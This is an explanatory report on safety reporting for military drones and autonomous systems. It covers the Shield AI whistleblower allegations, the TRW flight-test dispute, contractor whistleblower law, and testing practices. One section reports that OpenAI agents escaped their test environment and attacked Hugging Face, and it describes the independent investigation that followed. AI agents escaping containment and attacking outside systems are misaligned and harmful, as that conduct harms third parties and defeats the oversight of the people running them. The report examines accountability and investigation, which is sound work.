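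Of the reported V-BAT failures, this comes closest to what most people mean by an AI failure, because the drone failed to detect the other aircraft. The cause could still have been a sensor, a setting or a lost data link. A missed detection is also an ordinary result when testing a new detection function. Test teams normally keep the two aircraft at different heights so that they won't collide if the function fails. The more worrying question is why these two were close enough to need an evasive manoeuvre with a child aboard.

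Claims Journal (2026), an insurance news site, reports that the former manager's lawsuit alleges the flight was unauthorised and the manoeuvre injured the child. The lawsuit also alleges that Shield AI refused to report the incident and promoted the pilot to chief standardisation pilot. The event was a mishap if the child was hurt and a near miss if not. The article does not say how serious the alleged injury was or to whom Shield AI should have reported the incident.

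### Jacob Miller's allegations

The former manager is Jacob Miller, who worked on product development. He says he sat on Shield AI's Mishap Review Board, which oversees investigations of crashes and injuries during testing, and that the company removed him after he complained about aircraft safety. If he was on the board, he was in a good position to know how its reports changed.

In a complaint to the US Department of Labor, Miller alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in internal mishap reports to "create a falsely favorable narrative". According to Reuters, which reviewed the complaint, he says the revised data helped the company win contracts with Naval Air Systems Command, which buys the US Navy's aircraft, and with Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. He also alleges that during one test the company told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when someone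 was piloting it manually. Ukraine declined to comment, and the other buyers didn't respond.

Changing a mishap report is not improper in itself. A first draft might give the cause as "unknown, possibly software", and the final version might say "motor failure" because engineers have since taken the motor apart. The change is falsification if the person making it knows that the evidence supports a different cause. An investigator could compare the saved versions of each report with the raw flight data and ask who made each change and why.

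The allegation about Greece should be easier to check, because a drone's log normally records its control mode and the commands it receives from the ground. But a pilot may take over during a demonstration for good safety reasons, so anyone checking would have to compare the logs with what the company told the Greek officers at the time.

Miller filed his lawsuit in a Texas federal court on 28 May 2026. Brewer (2026), a legal reporter, says it alleges data fraud and retaliation. The suit also accuses a senior director of sexual harassment, which has no bearing on whether anyone altered crash reports. The director did not respond to reporters.

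Accounts of how Miller left the company differ. According to Claims Journal, Miller says the company put him on "retaliatory administrative leave" in December 2025, and his lawyers say he left about a month before he sued. Reuters reports that he alleges the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Both accounts could be accurate if the company suspended him and then dismissed him.

Reuters also reports that at least three employees who raised safety concerns were fired or left within 18 months. That could fit retaliation, but people also leave fast-growing companies for other reasons. Shield AI hired a law firm, Littler Mendelson, to investigate complaints about air safety and a hostile work environment. Reuters could not find out what the firm concluded.

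In the table below, a statement is "established" if an official body, a public record or the party it embarrasses has confirmed it. It is "reported" if journalists have it from their own sources, and "alleged" if only one side in the dispute asserts it.

| Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V-BAT propellers injured two people's hands | Established | Shield AI for 2024, Romania's defence ministry for 2026 |
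| Shield AI paused flights in February 2026 | Established | Its own announcement |
| Crashes destroyed more than 50 of about 200 company-run V-BATs | Reported | Two people, through Reuters |
| A V-BAT failed to detect a Cessna with a child on board | Reported | Two people, through Reuters |
| The evasive manoeuvre injured the child | Alleged | Miller's lawsuit |
| Customers have had only 10 operational mishaps | Alleged | Shield AI |
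| A broken safety rule, not a defect, caused the 2026 injury | Alleged | Shield AI |
| The company falsified mishap reports and misled Greece | Alleged | Miller's Labor Department complaint |
| The company retaliated against Miller | Alleged | Miller's complaint and lawsuit |

The reported crashes make Miller's account more plausible, because a company losing three drones a month would have bad news to hide, but they don't show that it hid any. Miller and Shield AI both have a financial interest in the outcome of his case, and Shield AI's is much larger.

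### Money after the complaint

The allegations have not stopped Shield AI's government work. Romania said its $30 million V-BAT agreement remained in effect after the injury. The Pentagon also confirmed a contract for the X-BAT, a planned jet-powered drone that would fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2026, the company had asked the Pentagon for $500 million towards four prototypes, out of a total cost of $1.3 billion.

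On 8 October, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Navy had added $150 million to an existing prototype agreement. The company put total company and government investment in the X-BAT at $400 million. Williams (2026) reported that the first flight was then months away.

The X-BAT is expected to use the V-BAT's flight controls, according to a company presentation that Reuters reviewed. If faulty flight controls caused some of the crashes and a mishap report gave another cause, engineers could carry the fault into a drone that costs about 30 times as much. The Navy may have examined the crash data and ruled this out, but the Pentagon didn't say so in its public reply, which was about accepting risk.

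No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported in either of Miller's cases. His lawsuit could produce the most useful evidence, because a court can order the company to hand over earlier drafts of its reports.

### TRW and the 1997 flight test

One such dispute, from the 1990s, ended without an answer. Nira Schwartz was an engineer at TRW, a US contractor writing software for a missile interceptor. An enemy missile could release decoys such as balloons along with its warhead, and above the atmosphere they would all travel together. TRW's software had to identify the warhead by comparing features of each object's infrared signal with reference data for warheads and decoys.

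TRW dismissed Schwartz in 1996. She sued, alleging that the company had told the government the software worked when it knew that it didn't. She later made the same allegation about a flight test in June 1997. In that test, a sensor built by Boeing, the lead contractor, flew past a mock warhead and several decoys and recorded them. No intercept was attempted. Boeing and TRW reported that the test had met its main objectives and that the software had picked out the warhead when it analysed the recordings afterwards.

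GAO, the congressional audit office, published two reviews in 2002. It found that the contractors had disclosed the main problems in writing, but in stages. Their first report, in August 1997, mentioned that the sensor had some faults and often detected targets where there were none. Briefing charts in December added that the software's confidence in its identifications had not always been high.

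The contractors did not state in writing until April 1998 that the claim of success rested on about a third of the recorded target signals. They also disclosed then that TRW had cut down the reference data to match the signals it was analysing. Government officials told GAO that they had been told all of this orally by late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of those conversations.

There can be good reasons to leave out data, and the sensor had been noisy. But choosing the data after the flight makes the test much easier to pass. It is similar to testing face recognition software by throwing away two-thirds of the photographs and then removing from the album anyone who doesn't appear in the rest. A careful team would have set the rules for excluding data before the flight, just as a scoring conference should agree on its definitions before a trial.

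In 1998, the government asked a team of outside scientists and engineers to review the software within two months. The team found weaknesses but concluded that the software was well designed and worked properly. It predicted success in a future test if the targets behaved as expected. That is a significant condition, because in a real attack the enemy would choose the decoys. GAO pointed out that the team had used data processed by Boeing and TRW, not the raw recordings. The review therefore couldn't establish whether the software had picked out the warhead in 1997.

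GAO did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud. Its findings support Schwartz's doubts about the claim of success, but they make it hard to argue that the contractors never told the government. By then, the dispute mattered less in practice because the missile defence programme had chosen Raytheon's competing interceptor in 1998.

The Justice Department declined to join Schwartz's suit against TRW. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure could harm national security. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether TRW had lied.

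The privilege comes from an accident during a military test. In 1948, a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing three civilian engineers and others on board. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report, but in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let the government withhold it. About half a century later, a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report, which described an engine fire and maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment. An appeals court refused to reopen the case, partly because even ordinary details about the aircraft might have been sensitive in 1953.

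### Protection for contractors' employees

The main US protection for whistleblowers on Pentagon contracts is section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code. A contractor may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes, even if mistakenly, is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include breaking a law related to a Pentagon contract, grossly mismanaging one, and creating "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

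The law protects only disclosures made to certain recipients. These include members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement and the courts. They also include company staff whose job is to investigate or correct misconduct, so telling the head of safety counts, but complaining to a colleague may not. Journalists and foreign customers are not included. An engineer who told the Greek military about a faked demonstration could therefore lose this protection, even though Greece would be the victim.

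Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, within three years of the retaliation. They only need to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the department then has 30 days to decide whether to order relief, such as reinstatement with back pay. An employee who gets no decision or no relief can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

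The law excludes most disclosures about work for intelligence agencies and creates no right to disclose classified information. It also refers to contracts and grants, but many newer companies use prototype agreements, which are legally neither. An engineer whose company has only such an agreement may have to argue that the law applies, unless the agreement contains equivalent terms.

### Aviation complaints

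A separate law protects people who report violations of federal aviation safety rules. They have only 90 days after the retaliation to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA investigates and issues findings. If either side objects, a department administrative law judge hears the case from the start.

Miller's Labor Department complaint is with the department's Office of Administrative Law Judges, which suggests that OSHA may already have dealt with it. The press reports don't mention any findings or name the law he is relying on.

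If the complaint relies on the aviation law, Shield AI may argue that the law doesn't cover the company. The law was written for airlines, and since 2020 it has also covered holders of federal aircraft design and production certificates and their suppliers. A maker of military drones may not hold such a certificate. A judge could then dismiss the complaint without examining any mishap reports.

A similar dispute has arisen in civil aviation. Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk, Boeing's pilotless air taxi company, alleges that Wisk fired her in March 2025 for reporting cuts to software testing. Walsh (2026), in *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues*, reports that her concerns were about the system that handles flight control and navigation. According to Popa (2026), in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit over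 rushed software*, she says Wisk made the cuts to meet a 2025 flight deadline and dismissed her weeks after her second internal report. Wisk and Boeing declined to comment, and her claims are also unproven. She sued in a California state court, where the 90-day limit doesn't apply.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly uses false statements to get money from the federal government. Schwartz sued under the act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers.

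Suppose a company sells the Navy drones for $20 million after hiding a fault that makes them worth only $15 million. The Navy has lost $5 million. The company would owe three times that, or $15 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the Justice Department took over the case, the employee who brought it would receive 15% to 25%, or between $2.25 million and $3.75 million. If the employee pursued it alone and won, the share would be 25% to 30%.

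These rewards can make up for a lost career, but they also give employees a reason to describe an honest engineering disagreement as fraud. Courts limit this by requiring that the false statement be material, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. A company under suspicion could therefore point to its later contracts, although the argument would be weak if officials knew only of an allegation.

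None of the press reports describes Miller's lawsuit as filed on the government's behalf. Such cases start under seal, so outsiders might not know if he or someone else had filed one. The act also probably wouldn't cover the alleged deception of Greece if Greece bought its drones directly from Shield AI, because no US money would be involved.

Private suits under the act face a constitutional challenge. In September 2024, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed a healthcare fraud case, *Zafirov*, ruling that the person who brought it was exercising executive power without having been appointed as an officer of the United States. In her view, officials who answer to the president should decide whom to sue for defrauding the government.

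The main argument against her ruling is that the first Congress passed several laws that let private people sue over public wrongs, and few objected at the time. A person who brings one case also holds no continuing office, and the Justice Department can take over the case or ask the court to dismiss it. Most courts that have considered the question have upheld these suits, including the federal appeals court that covers Texas, in 2001.

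The historical argument seems stronger, but some Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about the suits. An appeals court heard the *Zafirov* case in December 2025. Its decision would bind federal courts only in Florida, Georgia and Alabama unless the Supreme Court took up the question. Even if private suits ended, the Justice Department could still sue companies for fraud, and the act's separate ban on retaliation would probably survive.

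### What companies have to disclose

Companies also have duties of their own, which usually depend on clauses in their contracts. Three standard clauses matter most for a test anomaly:

- On larger contracts, the company must tell the agency's inspector general promptly in writing if it has credible evidence that somebody committed certain kinds of fraud in connection with the contract. If managers knowingly fail to do so, the government can bar the company from new contracts.
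- Companies must report serious defects in widely used parts to a shared government and industry database within 60 days. This helps if a bad batch of bolts has gone to several manufacturers, but not if the fault is in software that only one drone uses.
- Many Pentagon contracts require notice within 72 hours of credible information about a defect that could cause death, serious injury or the loss of a weapon system.

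The 72-hour clause comes closest to covering the V-BAT crashes, but it applies only to equipment that the government acquires or has serviced under the contract. The loss of a drone from the company's own fleet would not by itself require a report, but it would if investigators traced the crash to a fault that delivered drones shared. The company therefore has to decide whether its customers' aircraft have the same fault, and an altered mishap report could change that decision.

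The government began rewriting its general buying rules in 2025, so the wording in a particular contract matters more than the standard text. Prototype agreements include these clauses only if the two sides add them.

### One engineer's options

Suppose an engineer works on a drone that her company is selling to the Navy under an ordinary contract. She finds that the autopilot on a crashed drone had misread the drone's height. A manager changes the cause in the mishap report to "operator error" and sends the report to the Navy. On 1 March 2027, she reports the change to the company's head of safety, whose job includes investigating misconduct, and on 1 April the company dismisses her.

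| Route | Where she files | Deadline | What she could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety complaint, if the law covers her company | OSHA | 30 June 2027 | Her job back, lost pay and compensation |
| Contractor employee complaint | The Pentagon's inspector general | 1 April 2030 | Her job back, lost pay and compensation |
| Retaliation under the False Claims Act | Federal court | 1 April 2030 | Her job back and double the lost pay |
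| Fraud suit on the government's behalf | Federal court, under seal | Usually six years after the false claim | A share of what the government recovers |

The 90-day deadline for the aviation route is the shortest and the easiest to miss. An engineer who spends the spring looking for another job and hires a lawyer in July has already missed it. If the company had suspended her on 10 March before dismissing her in April, the 90 days for challenging the suspension would have started that day and ended on 8 June.

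If she complains to the inspector general on 1 June 2027 and hears nothing, she can normally go to court after 210 days, on 28 December. By then she would have been out of work for almost nine months. A fraud suit may take years, and she can't discuss it publicly while it is under seal. If the facts are in the news before she files, the court may dismiss the fraud suit unless she is an original source of the information.

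None of these routes makes the Navy stop flying the drone. To stop the flights, she would also have to tell the officials who oversee the contract, preferably as soon as she saw the altered report. The law also protects that disclosure.

An engineer's confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop her from reporting fraud to government investigators, and she can't sign away her rights as a contractor's employee. Federal law also protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. But if she copies thousands of files when she leaves, the company may sue her over those unrelated to what she reported. An engineer who doesn't know these rules may obey the agreement, and former Anduril workers gave such agreements as a reason for staying anonymous.

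If a flight log is classified, a whistleblower can't take it home or show it to a lawyer who lacks a clearance. She can tell the inspector general's cleared investigators where it is, and they can get it from the company. In a lawsuit, the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did against Schwartz, even if the company had deceived the Navy itself.

Losing her security clearance could do more damage than losing her job, because most other employers in her field would require one. Her company can't revoke it, but it has a duty to report information that raises doubts about a cleared employee, and a hostile manager could abuse that duty. The government might then suspend her clearance while it investigates. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have been very reluctant to review the reasons for clearance decisions. The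 company could also move her to an unclassified project, where she would keep her clearance and salary but lose access to the crash reports.

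## Company practices that bring anomalies out earlier

Legal protection for whistleblowers mostly helps after a company has punished somebody. To hear about faults sooner, a company can change how it runs tests, keeps records and treats people who report problems. The practices below are not new, and a company can adopt any of them as written policy without changing what happens in trials.

### Limits agreed before the run

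Before a trial, a test team can write down what counts as a pass and what ends the run early. For an autonomous boat, losing the command link for ten seconds might end the run. Written limits make it harder to choose a convenient definition of success afterwards, as Boeing and TRW could when they selected their data after the 1997 flight. The limits also make a near miss count as a failure if the boat broke one of them.

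Setting limits in advance makes the planning meeting longer and ends some good runs early. Kapusta and colleagues expect clear completion criteria and approval gates to speed up fielding, because developers would know what they had to show. The limits become a formality if they are so wide that no boat could fail, or if a manager waives them on the day. To prevent this, someone outside the programme should approve any change, and the original limit should stay in the record.

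Written limits can't cover everything, so anyone on the team should also be able to stop a run. A technician who sees smoke shouldn't have to persuade a manager first. If an unnecessary halt wastes $5,000 of range time and the drone is worth $2 million, halting is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.25% chance of saving the drone. Most sensible halts will therefore turn out to have been unnecessary, and a manager who demands an explanation for each halt will teach the team to wait until they are certain.

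People may have the right to stop a run but never use it, especially if they believe, as in the Ajax trials, that they should put up with problems. A company can check for this by comparing the runs people stopped with the runs that broke a limit according to its logs. If nobody stopped any of 500 runs, but 12 of them broke a limit, people probably didn't feel free to speak up.

### Records that the test team can't edit

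A vehicle can record its own behaviour automatically, so the record doesn't depend on people, who forget things, get tired of paperwork and leave out embarrassing details. The vehicle can send the file to a server where the test team can read it but not change it. Engineers can correct a mistake by adding a note, but the original entry stays.

A common safeguard is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. If the company sends its customer the hashes every day, the customer can later check whether a file is still the original. These hashes would help settle a dispute like the one over Shield AI's mishap reports. But a hash can't show that a sensor was working or that the recorder was on.

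Storing trial data is fairly cheap. If a drone records a terabyte a day for 200 days, keeping the data would cost about $4,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Engineers' time costs much more, and automatic logging does little to reveal anomalies if nobody looks at the files. Software can flag unusual readings, but someone has to set it up well and respond to the alerts.

The customer can also look at the raw data, because a company's summary contains only what the company chose to include. The outside review of TRW's software had a similar weakness, because it relied on data the contractors had already processed. The Air Force joined General Atomics in reviewing the YFQ-42A crash, but a customer with permanent access to the data could also examine flights that ended normally.

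Companies have reasonable objections to sharing raw data with the customer. It can reveal trade secrets, and an inexperienced official may mistake a harmless reading for a fault. The customer also needs its own analysts. A reluctant company can hand over 40 terabytes without explaining the file format, or offer a dashboard that shows only processed results.

Checking a few flights at random takes less work than checking them all. Suppose a company flies 100 times a month and misdescribes ten of those flights. A customer who picks five at random each month and recalculates their results has a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten in any given month, and a 96% chance of including at least one misdescribed flight over six months.

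### Getting people to report

Logs don't record some problems, such as an operator misunderstanding a warning. A protected reporting channel lets people report these without going through their own manager, and the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. The channel does little good without staff to read the reports and reply, or in a team so small that everyone can guess who wrote a report.

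The best-known evidence on blame and reporting comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson of Harvard studied medication errors in eight nursing units. She expected better teams to make fewer mistakes but found that they reported higher error rates, according to AAMC, the association of US medical schools. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) gives the example of one unit that reports an error every 500 patient days and another that reports one every 50.

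Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A colleague who didn't know the error figures then observed the units and found large differences in how openly staff discussed errors. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Managers in more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

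Edmondson (1996) concluded in *Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done* that groups differed in how often errors happened and in how likely members were to detect and learn from them. The study covered only eight units in two hospitals, and it doesn't show that the units with the most reports were the safest. Later results vary. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, a review of hospital research, includes a study of 28 units in which a non-punitive response to error and a willingness to report were associated with fewer unintended events. Both results could be right if open teams report more at first and then fix the causes.

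Civil aviation has tried protected reporting on a much larger scale. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

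The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, asked NASA, which can't, to run a reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out when the FAA will waive a fine or a licence suspension for someone who has broken a rule and reported it:

- The violation was inadvertent.
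- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned about it.

The FAA can still record that the person broke the rule. Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it. NASA then removes identifying details, returns the part of the form with the person's name on it, and destroys the original.

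NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it alerts organisations that can fix it, such as an airport with confusing runway markings. It has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency doesn't verify the reports. Someone seeking protection from a fine may describe their own role too favourably.

A defence company could copy the promise not to punish honest mistakes, but it couldn't waive a penalty that its customer imposes. Anonymity is also harder to protect in a test team of six than among the hundreds of thousands of people who work in aviation. Several contractors could address this by paying a neutral body to collect reports, remove identifying details and share the lessons. The body's staff would need security clearances, and rival companies would have to trust it. The effort might be worthwhile because a fault that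 one company knows about can endanger another company's boat, as the collision off California showed.

### When more reports are good news

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023, and NASA took the surge as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. By contrast, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats a fall in reports to its own programme as encouraging, though the foundation plans to check that people haven't just grown tired of reporting. Either interpretation may be right, but the number of reports alone can't confirm it. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating NASA's reports as statistically valid data.

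The number of reports also depends on the amount of activity. NASA received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. From 2020 to 2023, reports rose by 62% and safety alerts by 52%. The share of reports that led to an alert therefore fell slightly, so there is no sign that the reported hazards were becoming more serious. This isn't proof that they weren't, because analysts' judgement and workload also affect the number of alerts.

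A drone company can do better, because its vehicles record many anomalies whether or not anyone reports them. In this invented example, the company flies 1,000 hours every quarter, and reports triple from one quarter to the next:

| | First quarter | Next quarter, if people report more | Next quarter, if the drone gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Anomalies in the automatic logs | 100 | 90 | 300 |
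| Share of logged anomalies that staff reported | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| Crashes | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Staff reports rise by the same amount in both cases, but only the third column shows a deteriorating drone. The log is the better guide here. If the risk of a crash had stayed the same over the two quarters, there would still be a 13% chance that nine or more of the 13 crashes fell in the second. An increase from 100 logged anomalies to 300 is far too large to be chance, provided nobody changed the threshold for recording one.

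A company should also look at what people report. An increase in reports of minor faults, arriving sooner and with fewer repeats, suggests that people are speaking up and managers are responding. If the increase comes from repeated reports of the same unfixed fault, it suggests that managers are not responding.

### A safety line outside the programme

Reports also need to reach someone who doesn't lose by acting on them. An independent safety line gives safety engineers their own budget and boss, so the programme manager can't quietly overrule them or affect their promotion. This addresses the conflict of interest a manager faces when responsible for both safety and the delivery date.

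NASA tried a strong version of this after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. After the criticism that followed the Challenger accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, but it didn't. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

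The board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Under the recommendation, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority alone would have granted waivers from technical standards and decided "what is and is not an anomalous event". It would also have run the hazard reporting systems and independently checked that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would have funded it directly.

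NASA's chief engineer gave experienced individuals, called warrant holders, authority equal to a programme manager's on questions of human safety. Programme managers neither paid nor supervised them. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reports private complaints about how long the risk assessments for the next shuttle flight were taking, though the chairman of the shuttle's mission management team praised the warrant holders' "serious independent engineering evaluation".

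The group that monitored NASA's return to flight judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations (SpaceRef published its statement). But in early 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. This put decisions closer to people who knew the hardware, but made the authority less separate from the programmes' daily work.

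NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* says that under the revised system, the engineers who held technical authority still had separate funding, and engineering managers signed their appraisals. Their decisions on waivers from agency standards were binding, although a programme manager could appeal. For example, if the agency required a tank to withstand 1.5 times its normal pressure and a project had chosen 2 times, the project could later lower its figure to 1.5 on its own but needed approval for 1.4.

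In other disputes, the technical authority's objections went to more senior people. The programme manager could proceed "at risk" in the meantime, as long as those people knew. NASA kept the technical authority independent but gave it less power to stop work than the board had wanted.

NASA still uses this system and now calls an objection a "formal dissent". It hasn't prevented every management failure. In February 2026, NASA reported on the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner, a spacecraft that lost manoeuvrability as it approached the space station. Investigators found hardware failures, gaps in testing the parts, and "leadership missteps". The finding about leadership doesn't establish whether the technical authority gave bad advice or managers ignored good advice.

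A safety head can report to the chief executive instead of the programme manager, but the chief executive wants the contract too. A direct line from the safety head to the customer's safety officials reduces that problem. The arrangement adds to the salary bill and sometimes causes delays. It becomes a formality if the safety head's bonus depends on deliveries, or if managers ask for the safety team's opinion after announcing the date. A 30-person startup may have to hire an outside engineer, because all its employees work on the same drone.

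### Approvals that expire

An assurance case has to explain why its evidence supports its claims. Suppose a company claims that its drone stays inside a marked area and cites 200 successful flights. If an update changes how the drone calculates its position, the flight record is still accurate, but it no longer shows how the new version will behave. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them create only the appearance of assurance.

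A company can make approvals expire when the software changes. It links each claim to the parts of the system it depends on, and a named person outside the development team decides whether the old evidence still applies. If six of 40 claims depend on the navigation code, a navigation update suspends those six until the team has tested them again. At half a day each, the tests take three days, which is a lot for a company that updates its software weekly. The company could reduce the work by automating some of the tests or combining updates.

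After a company retrains a model, it may need to check all 40 claims, at least quickly. An AI agent with a memory can change without any update, so its approval also needs an expiry date. Kapusta and colleagues propose making any declaration of assurance depend on continued checks. A company can defeat these checks by calling every update "minor", or by renewing an approval without running a test.

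### Outside investigators at OpenAI

A company can also let outsiders examine what went wrong. A recent example comes from OpenAI, a civil AI company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and data. The dates below come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

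| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
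| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to identify its own agents. It admitted this a day later and published the full reports five weeks after that. OpenAI had recorded the data but acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the first signs to well before July.

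OpenAI's staff investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote a separate report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI arranged for them to talk to staff.

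The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This makes their findings more credible than a company's own account.

Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on it. That left it mostly to OpenAI to explain why nobody had acted on the earlier signs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had asked for outside researchers in such cases to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR's public thanks to OpenAI mention transcripts and conversations with staff, but not running the models or searching the training data.

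A defence contractor could offer similar terms to investigators with security clearances. Much of their report might have to stay secret, but the customer could still read it. The contractor should agree the terms before anything goes wrong, because afterwards it will know which events it would prefer to keep out of the investigation.

### A drone crosses a boundary

In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, test the same drone, which must stay inside a marked area. Alder follows all the practices above and Birch follows none. The drone should turn back 50 metres before the edge, but a software update the week before made its calculated position lag two seconds behind its real one. At 45 metres per second, the error is 90 metres, so the drone flies 40 metres past the edge before it turns back, without hitting anything. Its own log shows that it stayed inside the area, and only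 the range's tracking radar shows the crossing.

At Birch, a technician sees the drone leave the area on radar. The operator's screen shows the drone still inside, so the team leader assumes the radar is wrong. The test plan only required the drone to complete a circuit, which it did, so the run passes. Nobody saves the radar data.

A week later, Birch flies the drone for customers at 70 metres per second. The error is now 140 metres, and the drone goes 90 metres past the edge, which is further than the 80 metres between the edge and the customers' car park.

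At Alder, the update suspends the approval for flying near people, so the team first repeats the boundary flights at an empty end of the range. The test plan counts a boundary crossing as a failure if either the radar or the drone's log records it. The technician calls a halt, and the drone lands.

Both records are already on a server where the team can't edit them. An engineer compares them and finds the two-second lag. The comparison also shows why earlier, slower flights looked normal. At half the speed, the error is 45 metres, and the drone turns back with five metres to spare.

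The programme manager suggests flying the demonstration at half speed without fixing the fault. Alder's safety engineer, who doesn't report to the manager, refuses to restore the approval until the team has fixed the lag and repeated the fast flights. The customer receives the raw data, and the team enters the fault in the company's failure reporting system. The repair takes three days, and the demonstration happens a week late.

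Without the range's radar, Alder could still have missed the fault, because the drone's log contained the same error as its navigation. Birch could also have been lucky, because at 45 metres per second its drone would have turned back well short of the car park, and the customers would probably have thought the flight went perfectly.

In that case, Alder's summary for the month would list a failed run, a halt and a late demonstration, while Birch's would list only successes. A customer who compared only the summaries would probably choose Birch. If Birch had kept its radar data, a customer who asked both companies for the radar and onboard records of the same flights could find the lag in an afternoon.

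## Government testing and rules for military AI

A government that doesn't trust a contractor's summaries can run its own tests of the product. In the US, each armed service has an organisation for operational tests. For the largest and most important programmes, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also approves the test plans and writes its own evaluation of the results.

### What an independent tester can see

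A company normally checks whether its drone meets the specification, and the programme office checks whether the company has delivered what the contract requires. Suppose the contract says the drone must recognise a truck from two kilometres away in clear air, and it does so 95% of the time. An operational tester then gives the drone to a tired crew on a dusty day, with a jammer running and the trucks under nets. If the crew finds only 40% of the trucks, the company has still met its contract and has no failure to report.

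Independent testers can also judge the test itself. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. One reason for the lower ratings was that the tested systems didn't represent the ones troops would receive. A programme office could truthfully announce that its drone had passed a test without disclosing that the tested drone ran different software from the version troops would get.

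Congress created the office in 1983 after several weapons performed badly. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) names two of them, the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun. According to press accounts of a demonstration in 1982, the Sergeant York's computer swung its guns towards the stand where visiting officers were sitting. The manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, blamed water that got into the electronics when somebody washed the vehicle. After further tests in 1985, the new office's director reported that the gun didn't protect troops effectively. The defence secretary cancelled it after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

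### How findings reach commanders and Congress

The office's director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so an armed service can't keep an unwelcome finding to itself. By law, a major programme generally can't go beyond a small initial production run until the relevant congressional committees receive the director's report. The office can't veto a purchase, so the Pentagon may still buy a weapon that the director considers ineffective, but Congress will know about the problem when it votes on funding.

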